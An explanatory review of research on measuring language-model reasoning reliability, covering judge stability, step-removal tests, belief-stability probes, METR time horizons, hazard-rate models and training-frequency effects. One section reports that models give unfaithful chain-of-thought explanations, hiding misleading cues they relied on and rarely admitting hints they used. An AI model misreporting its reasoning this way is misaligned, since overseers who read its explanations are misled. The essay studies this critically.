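One way to look beyond a system's answer is to compare the reasons it gives on repeated runs. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) did this with four models acting as judges. The judges checked 320 machine-written performance reviews and career statements against a list of yes-or-no criteria and gave a short justification with each verdict. Each judge repeated every check 90 times at temperature zero.

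Repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time on average. To compare the justifications, Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or claim each relied on, grouped close matches, and measured the share of runs in the largest group.

| Criterion | Runs giving the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Contains a required phrase about areas for growth | 99% |
| Gives at least two project examples | 96% |
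| Has a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Sounds action-oriented | 35% |
| Has no more than 200 words | 19% |

When checking the word limit, a judge might count 185 words on one run and 192 on another. At most one of these counts can be right, so the justification is unreliable. Shergadwala suggests that the judges invented the numbers afterwards to support their verdicts. However, the output format put the justification before the verdict, and both counts are below the 200-word limit. A judge with only a rough sense of length would give different counts but the same verdict on each run, without inventing numbers to defend it.

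The low figure for action-oriented writing is less worrying. A judge that cites "transform" on one run and "lead" on another may have two good reasons for the same conclusion, but the measure can't distinguish it from a judge with several bad reasons. The measure also depends on the number of runs, because a few chance matches make up a large share of a small sample. For the 200-word limit, the largest group contained 33% of the runs in sets of five but 19% of all 90 runs.

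The high agreement between verdicts is not strong evidence of careful judging either, because a judge that always returned "yes" would agree with itself every time. On one criterion, agreement was 99.8%, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Shergadwala treats the low value as a known artefact of lopsided data and prefers a different correction, which gave 0.996. The study did not test whether the verdicts were right, so it cannot show how many of the stable ones were wrong.

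### Removing a step

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested whether models use the reasoning they write, which comparing justifications does not show. They asked 16 models to reason step by step, removed one sentence at a time, and had each model answer again from the question and the remaining sentences. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also gave each model every sentence alone with the question. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that led back to the original answer in this test. They take high necessity and low sufficiency as the sign that a model uses its reasoning.

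| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Necessity, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |

The film-review task was to say whether a review was positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, which has little effect on their answers. They classify cases like Kimi's on mathematics as scaffolding instead. Kimi solved 2% of the problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out its steps, yet removing any one step almost never changed the answer.

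Kimi's result shows why low necessity is hard to interpret. Its text clearly mattered as a whole, though hardly any single sentence did. In the seedling problem, deleting "6 × 12 = 72" leaves "72 − 20 = 52", which still contains the answer, and a strong model can also redo the missing step from the question. Low necessity may therefore reflect competence. Six small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, averaged 55% necessity on school mathematics, far above GPT-5.4's 8.8%, but this doesn't show that they reason better.

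A model that can get its answer either from its written steps or by rereading the question will give the same answer whichever single step is missing, so two independent routes could be enough to explain GPT-5.4's 0.1% necessity on film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty argue that this explanation would take at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd, because necessity can be at most 1/k with k routes. But under that inequality, 1,000 is the maximum number of routes, not the minimum.

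High necessity can also come from errors in extracting the answers. On a news-classification task, the software that extracted Claude's answers at first picked out the wrong words. Correcting it raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Without the correction, Claude would have appeared to depend heavily on its reasoning.

The figures for o4-mini may have a similar fault. Its sufficiency on film reviews was 1.6%, even though the prompt included the review and random guessing between the two possible answers would have matched the original answer about half the time. Such a low figure suggests that many answers were missing or unreadable, which would also inflate necessity. A limit on output length is one possible cause. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often used up a 256-token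 limit on internal reasoning before it gave an answer. Whether this happened to o4-mini is unknown, but its results need checking before anyone bases a theory on them.

### Whether reinforcement learning explains the differences

Basu and Chakraborty say that the critical difference between models is reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They describe only three of their 16 models as having had this training: o4-mini and the two versions of DeepSeek-R1. All three score high on mathematics, but they are weak evidence for the claim.

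The two DeepSeek models are distilled. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate text written by the full R1, which had gone through reinforcement learning. Since both imitate the same teacher, they hardly count as independent cases. Basu and Chakraborty put Grok-4's reasoning mode in the other group, but they acknowledge that its developer, xAI, has not disclosed how it trained the model and that they classified it by its behaviour. Its low necessity therefore can't confirm that models without this training have low necessity.

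Even this grouping has exceptions. Nemotron-Ultra is in the group without reinforcement learning but scored 88.7% on mathematics, slightly above o4-mini. MiniMax-M2.5, which they call a general-purpose model, scored higher on film reviews than the larger DeepSeek-R1. They also compare models from the same company, such as GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, but these can differ in much besides reinforcement learning, including data and size.

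*RFEval* (2026) points in the opposite direction. It gives models passages of faulty reasoning that lead towards a chosen wrong answer but stop just before stating it, with no hedging or self-correction. According to Basu and Chakraborty, it found that RLVR lowered the faithfulness of models' reasoning by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Misleading a model is a different test from deleting its reasoning steps, so the two results need not conflict. Together, though, they make it hard to say that reinforcement learning simply makes models use their reasoning more.

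### When an answer ought to change

An unchanged answer can also be a sign of good reasoning. A reliable reasoner should notice a mistake inserted into its chain of thought and still reach the right answer, but a test that looks only for changed answers would count this as a failure to use the text. Basu and Chakraborty found a hint of this tension when they gave models their own reasoning with a wrong answer attached and asked whether the models agreed. Models that scored higher for using their steps tended to agree more often, but the correlation (0.53) was not statistically significant with only 11 models.

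Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, had 21 models answer a question, argue for a contradictory answer, and then reconcile the two. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, o3 and GPT-5-chat started with similar accuracy, but o3's fell from 97.1% to 93.6% and GPT-5-chat's fell from 96.4% to 56.2%.

The drops in accuracy are not directly comparable, because some models often failed to produce a contradictory answer. GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell by 10.4 points, but it contradicted itself on only 15.5% of the problems. If all of its net loss came from those problems, it lost about two-thirds of them. The same calculation gives 4% for o3, 29% for o4-mini and 47% for GPT-5-chat. So GPT-5-nano may look stable mainly because it was rarely challenged.

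A school mathematics problem has one right answer, so a model that first gives that answer must then argue for a false one. Abbasloo's test measures whether the model can reject an argument it has just written on request. Some of the losses may come from models that took the instruction to reconcile the answers as a request for compromise, but a reliable reasoner should not compromise on a mathematics problem.

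### Whether a belief survives alongside others

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, look at how a model's judgments bear on one another. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway". If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They start from a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which a stable belief must stay probable given anything else that the thinker does not disbelieve. That makes stability all-or-nothing, so they measure how often the condition holds:

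γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here P is the belief, x is any other statement that the model does not disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and Pr(P | x) is above t for 176 of them, γ is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues get these probabilities from a probe, a small classifier that they train to read the model's internal states, rather than by asking the model. For each statement, the probe gives the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither". They count the model as believing a statement if "true" is the most probable, and as not disbelieving it if either "true" or "neither" is. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes. To estimate Pr(P | x), they give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and take the probe's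 probability of "true".

They applied this to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in three domains: the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. In a typical model, a belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Training a model to follow instructions usually raised its stability but sometimes lowered it.

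To test whether the measure predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each was true, then challenged its answer three times as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the model's confidence changed more on average for the less stable beliefs, counting both increases and decreases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. Thirty out of 36 would be very unlikely by chance if the combinations were independent, but they share statements and model families. The typical difference was also small, between one and three percentage points per challenge.

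Despite the example about Oslo, a low score need not mean that a belief conflicts with the model's other beliefs. Most of the other statements have no bearing on P, and many are about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. Learning that Norminsk is in Jamoates should not affect anyone's belief that Surat is in India. If the probability falls, the model has failed to ignore irrelevant information, as in the tests that add irrelevant clauses to mathematics problems. The scores also depend on how they are estimated. A second method produced scores close to 1, though it ranked beliefs similarly. Dies and colleagues also point out that a false belief is highly stable if it withstands all counterevidence.

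### Six scores and accuracy

Şenol and colleagues combined several of these ideas in one framework. They ran seven models three times on each of 975 questions from four sets and scored the models on correctness and five other dimensions. They calculated how strongly each of the other five correlated with correctness across the 28 combinations of model and question set.

| Dimension | What it measures | Correlation with correctness |
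|---|---|---|
| Consistency | how often two runs give the same answer | 0.93 |
| Efficiency | correctness combined with brevity | 0.92 |
| Robustness | accuracy on rewordings of questions the model got right | 0.63 |
| Stability | similarity in meaning between the reasoning on different runs | 0.57 |
| Local coherence | how rarely a sentence contradicts the one before it | −0.08 |

Some of this agreement follows from how the measures are defined. The formula for efficiency includes correctness, and robustness counts only questions that the model first got right. The definition of consistency doesn't include correctness, but consistency can still rise with accuracy because right answers always match one another and wrong answers may not. The Princeton study's measure of outcome consistency, by contrast, did not depend on whether wrong answers matched.

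Şenol and colleagues originally reported that the dimensions were largely independent. In that version, they counted answers as consistent only if the full text matched, so "The answer is 30" and "5 × 6 = 30" were inconsistent. They later corrected this, along with errors in how they had marked answers for correctness. In the revised results, consistency scores closely follow accuracy, and the top five models stay in nearly the same order however the dimensions are weighted.

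Only local coherence still seems unrelated to the others, possibly because the measure is flawed. A second model checks each pair of neighbouring sentences for contradictions, and a one-sentence answer automatically gets a perfect score. Phi-2, a small model, had the highest coherence (0.86) and the lowest accuracy (43%). The faulty solution to the seedling problem, "The trays hold 62 seedlings. After selling 20, Mara has 52", could easily pass this check, because spotting the error takes arithmetic. The correlation, based on 28 overlapping data points, is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.29.

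### Whether the text shows the computation

A model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer, and this is the main limit of reading it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it does describe that computation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews extensive evidence of unfaithful reasoning. In some experiments, researchers put a misleading cue in the prompt, and models justified the answer it favoured without mentioning the cue. In others, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged the hints they used less than 20% of the time. If a model makes up its reasons, comparing them across runs or checking them for contradictions evaluates only the explanation.

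Internal measurements reduce this problem but do not remove it. The probes used by Dies and colleagues don't rely on a model's self-reports, but a probe can find information that the network never uses.

The best reply is that a model needs the text to solve hard enough problems. Kimi could solve almost no mathematics problems without writing out its steps, so the steps must have contributed something. Basu and Chakraborty also found that the same model can depend on its steps more on one task than on another. Removing a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when a made-up review contained a single cue, and 35% of the time when the review mixed praise and criticism. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure rose from 8% to 28%. Training cannot explain these differences, because each model's weights were the same in both cases. A chain of thought can therefore be a poor guide to the model's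 computation on an easy task and a better guide on a harder one.

This reply shows that the text matters, but not that the model uses each step as a reader would expect. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers change a model's internal state so that a particular new answer should follow. In the seedling problem, they might replace the model's internal representation of 72 with one of 82. If the model uses that step, its answer should change from 52 to 62. A change to any other number might only mean that the intervention damaged the computation. Deleting a sentence doesn't imply a particular new answer, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

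For some uses, the written argument matters even if it is unfaithful. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs it to be valid, and an auditor who reads that a document has 185 words needs the count to be right. The errors in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* could not be detected from the final answers, so giving a checker the correct answer did not help it find them.

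## How success falls as tasks get longer

A system has more chances to go wrong on a long task, so success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A gradual fall would be some evidence that reliability comes in degrees across tasks, while a sudden drop at a certain length would be evidence against this.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, not how long the AI system works on it. A time horizon is the task length at which a system has a given chance of success. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours.

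### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate. Each AI agent then tries every task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.

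In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) describes the logistic curve that it fits to these results. The curve can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The 80% horizon is then the length at which the curve crosses 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

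Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These values imply a β of about 1, and the same curve predicts a 20% chance of success on tasks nearly four hours long.

By 20 March 2026, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. METR stresses that such figures are rough. Its task suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Without the tasks that METR had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them.

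The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail these. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better.

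In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

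We may therefore be able to infer little about other work from horizons on METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these horizons greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict.

### A constant chance of failure

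METR chose the logistic curve because it fits the data reasonably well, not because of a theory about why agents fail. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested such a theory in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his theory, an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, is the same throughout.

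Suppose an agent must complete all n equal parts of a task and has an independent chance q of completing each one. Its chance of completing the task is then q^n, so doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If this holds however finely we divide the task, the chance of success must fall exponentially, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does. The 50% horizon, h, is then the agent's half-life:

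S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon for any success rate:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32h and the 99% horizon is about h/70, where h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 70 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about one hour.

Ord's formula, which puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, was fairly accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 50% horizon of 59 minutes gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. The formula was inaccurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite. That gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

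The ratio of 0.09 is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR read both values off one fitted curve and didn't separately find the length at which Opus 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time. The ratio equals (1/4)^(1/β), so it only measures how shallow the curve was, with a β of about 0.58. Part of that shallowness came from METR's fitting procedure, which until March 2026 included a penalty on steep curves that METR has since removed as a mistake.

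The ratio also changed when the tasks did. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite and put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes. A METR researcher later gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what seems to be the same model, in a reply to the LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The ratio is then 0.13, still well below 0.32.

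### A hazard rate that declines

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard rate to change. He used the Weibull model, which engineers and medical statisticians use to study how long machines and patients last. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises with time, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the further an agent gets into a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. With κ = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by 24% with each doubling of elapsed time.

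Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people who attempted the same tasks. Stronger models had lower hazard rates overall, but those rates didn't decline any faster. He suggests that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, whereas AI agents keep failing at a higher background rate.

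These results persuaded Ord that the hazard rate is probably not constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he takes 0.6 as a typical κ for AI agents, which gives an 80% horizon of 0.15h and a 99% horizon of about h/1,160, compared with h/70 in his original model. If all horizons double every 4.3 months, the LessWrong post's estimate for the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon did, compared with about two years if the hazard rate were constant.

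The data don't show which curve is right at success rates as high as 99%. In one comparison of 14 language models, the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve each fitted seven better. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

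Both curves imply a declining hazard rate. If METR's logistic curve describes survival through a task, its hazard rate falls throughout whenever β is 1 or less, as it was for Opus 4.5. So the fact that the two curves fit about equally well is no reason to return to a constant hazard rate for the suite as a whole.

But METR's results record whether each attempt passed, not when it went wrong, so Ord and Hamilton infer the hazard rate by comparing tasks of different lengths. If agents do better on two-hour tasks than their results on one-hour tasks would predict, the inferred hazard rate is lower in the second hour. This assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as difficult as a one-hour task.

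### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The hazard rate can also seem to decline because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of them. The other half are hard, and its chance is 50% per hour. The chance of failure per hour is constant within each group.

| Task length | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Success, all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the final hour |
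|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

We calculate the last column by comparing the success rate on all tasks at one length with the rate for tasks an hour shorter. The figure in that column falls from 30% to 11% because the agent soon fails most of the hard tasks, so the attempts still going are mostly on easy ones. Someone who saw only the combined results might conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works.

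The same thing happens with any mixture of constant hazard rates. The combined hazard rate is an average weighted by how many attempts in each group are still going, and it falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazard rates among those attempts. With enough groups, a mixture can exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with κ below 1. More data on overall success at each length therefore cannot show whether the hazard rate falls within tasks or only differs between them. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper but does not return to it in his revision.

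Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With only six to eight attempts per task, some of the consistent results must be luck, since an agent with a 90% chance of success will succeed on all six attempts 53% of the time. But if GPT-5 had had a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded six times in a row on fewer than 2% of them.

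The LessWrong post tried to allow for these differences with a model that gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on length. The model produces two kinds of 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is for a task picked at random from those of a given length, and it is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was 48 seconds.

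The post originally criticised METR for reporting the typical horizon. METR's researchers replied that their figure is closer to the marginal horizon, because they fit the curve to every task at each length, and the post's author conceded that it was not the typical one. A statistician who works with METR had also built a statistical model whose marginal 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. One suggested reason for the disagreement is that the post treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Both definitions are reasonable, but the marginal one is the right choice for predicting success on a new task when only its length is known.

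Mixing could also explain some of the difference in κ between people and AI agents. Hamilton's curve for people combines the results of individuals with different abilities, while each model has its own curve. Even if every individual had a constant hazard rate, combining their results would lower κ. People's lower κ therefore doesn't establish that they are better at recovering from mistakes, though they may well be.

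### Two reports of accelerating failure

Two papers from 2026 report the opposite pattern, in which the hazard rate rises as a task goes on. This would be important, because mixing tasks with constant hazard rates can make the combined rate fall but never rise.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four groups by how long they would take a person: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (over 2 hours). Mean success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

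They claim that success falls faster than a constant hazard rate would predict, but the observed averages fall more slowly. Their rule treats a medium task as twice as long as a short one and a long task as four times as long, so predicted success on long tasks is the fourth power of success on short tasks. Mean success on short tasks is 76.3%, which gives a prediction of 34% for long tasks, well below the observed 50.5%. A fairer prediction applies the rule to each model before averaging and gives 45.6%, which is still too low.

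| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mean of all ten | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. Of the other two, GLM-4.5 Air fell short by well within its margin of error, so only Qwen3 30B clearly declined faster than predicted. The paper highlights Qwen3 30B along with Mistral Nemo, which scored 12.1% on medium tasks when the rule predicts 28.6%. The medium-task results fit the claim better, since six models scored below their predictions, though one did so by only 0.2 percentage points.

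The fourth power is also hard to justify. A long task takes a person at least six times as long as any short one, and an exponent of six lowers the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, below its actual score. Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, the average score for software tasks fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while the average for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

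Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its attempts on short tasks before completing the first part, compared with 25% on very long tasks. They interpret this as a sign that one error leads to another. But an agent that fails before finishing the first part has had little time for errors to build up, so a more likely explanation is that the longest tasks were harder from the beginning.

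*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measures task length by the number of steps that depend on one another. Mittal tested nine models on artificial tasks such as tracking account balances, editing a string of characters, and following a hidden chain of links with a search tool. Mittal reports that success follows a geometric law, r^H, where r is the chance of getting each step right and H is the number of steps. The average r was 0.61, from which Mittal projects 42% success at eight steps.

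That projection does not follow from the formula, since 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. Mittal also projects 24% success at 100 steps, where the formula gives practically zero. Mittal does not explain the difference, but the figures make sense if he calculated r^H separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results. For example, r would average 0.61 if a quarter of the combinations never failed a step, another quarter got 95% of steps right, and the remaining half got 24.5% right.

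| Steps | 0.61^H | Average of r^H in the invented example | Mittal's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9% | 42% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 37% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 34% | 33% |
| 30 | less than 0.0001% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 25% | 24% |

If this is how Mittal got the projections, they describe a mixture rather than a typical agent. Most of the projected success on long tasks would come from a few combinations that rarely fail, and no single per-step reliability would describe the group.

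Mittal infers a rising hazard rate from a fall in the average accuracy of steps, from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third. However, this average seems to include steps taken after an agent's first mistake. Suppose an agent that has made no mistakes has a 5% chance of making one at each step, and every step after a mistake is also wrong. Its accuracy will be 77% at the fifth step and 46% at the fifteenth, although its hazard rate never changes. Measuring the hazard rate at a given step requires looking only at attempts with no earlier mistakes.

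The paper's results for following links are better evidence that the hazard rate rises over the course of a task. The scores suggest that each model made 15 attempts at each length. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 100% of the time at four steps, 87% at eight and 13% at sixteen. With a constant hazard rate, 87% at eight steps would mean 76% at sixteen, and the actual score is too far below that to be chance. Llama-3.3-70B similarly went from 67% to zero. At least on this task, some models did well up to a certain length and then failed abruptly.

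The cause of this drop is unclear. Across the study, 21% of attempts contained a reply that the software could not read as a valid action, and that share rose as tasks got longer. An agent could therefore fail because it stopped using the required format, even if it could still identify the right link to follow.

Mittal also tested whether success falls because inputs get longer, rather than because there are more steps. On the tasks that didn't involve following links, giving agents a shortened record of earlier steps made success fall faster as steps were added. This counts against input length as a simple explanation, but the shortened record may have left out information the agents needed.

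### Slips and missing methods

METR's data give some support to the idea that a single scale can rank systems by reliability. METR tested different curves by leaving out one group of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on that group. Predictions were best when every model had the same β. If all models share the same β, their curves never cross, and a model with a longer 50% horizon also has a longer horizon at 80% or 99%.

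The models in *Beyond pass@1* don't fit this pattern as well. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both solved about 75% of the short tasks, but Llama solved 54.5% of the very long ones and Qwen only 34.3%. This may be partly because the longer tasks required a different mix of skills, which suited Llama better.

A curve of success against length also shows little about why a system fails. Suppose one system knows how to do every step but makes a mistake on 1% of them at random. Another makes no such mistakes but has no method for 1% of the steps, which are scattered at random among the tasks. Both would complete about 37% of 100-step tasks, and their success rates would match at every other length too.

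Only repeated runs of each task can tell the two apart, as with systems A and B in the first section. GPT-5's results near its horizon suggest a mixture of both, since many tasks had the same outcome every time and others varied. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were less repeatable when models reasoned for longer, which suggests that slips account for more of the failures on long attempts.

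Even a failure that looks like a slip may not be a failure of reasoning. An agent can fail a long task because it misuses a tool, forgets a file name or reaches a limit on actions. Khanal and colleagues, for example, stopped attempts that used too many tokens or kept repeating the same action. The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how much reasoning it requires. In their study, some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25.

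## Comparing reliability with what was in the training data

Two tasks can take a person equally long but appear in a model's training data at very different rates. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, and the internet is full of worked examples. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder, but hardly anyone has a reason to do it. If a model's training history determines how reliably it reasons, it should do better on the temperature conversion.

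Researchers can take an already trained model, estimate how often a task, an input or an answer occurs in its training text, and check whether the model succeeds more often on common items than on rare ones. Because this design is observational, any other difference between common and rare items could also explain the result.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues made this approach well known with *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Autoregression means predicting each token from the text before it, which models do in pretraining. They argued that this training should still affect a model's behavior when people use it for something else, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks. GPT-4 got 33% of answers right when multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but none when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

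### Why a likely answer should be easier

McCoy and colleagues separate three kinds of probability. Task probability is how often text illustrates the task, and it matters because networks learn better from more examples. Input probability is how likely the question's text is, and it matters when a model needs experience with that particular text. Output probability is how likely the right answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question. They expected it to have a wider effect than input probability, for a reason that comes from Bayes' rule:

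P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the question. The second is how probable that answer is before anyone sees the question. When only one answer fits, as in arithmetic, the second factor shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are imperfect, so some wrong answers also seem to fit a little, and the network then favours whichever answer is more probable as text. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem the model learned to solve has this form, not that the model carries out this calculation.

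Suppose the only candidates are the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. If the right answer fits the question L times as well as the wrong one and, as a piece of text, is R times as likely, a model that samples in proportion to fit times likelihood succeeds with probability LR / (1 + LR).

| How much better the right answer fits | Right answer 10 times likelier as text | 10 times less likely | 1,000 times less likely |
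|---|---|---|---|
| No better | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 times | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
| 10,000 times | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 times | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The model in the first row has no method, yet it scores 91% on the most likely answers. As the method improves, the failures are confined to less and less likely answers. A test with only ordinary answers could therefore miss an effect of probability that is still present in the model.

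### The shift cipher

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". All 25 shifts follow the same rule, but people use some far more than others. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is a common way to hide spoilers in online forums. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious first example in a tutorial. McCoy and colleagues found that these three shifts were the most common in C4, a public collection of web text, with rot-13 about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

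GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences whose letters had been shifted by 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on every other shift. Difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap, since GPT-4 did well on shifts of 1 and 3 but not on a shift of 2.

| Which probability varied | Test for GPT-4 | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | decoding a shift of 3 or a shift of 2 | 76% | 2% |
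| Output | decoding rot-13 into ordinary sentences or scrambled ones | 51% | 13% |
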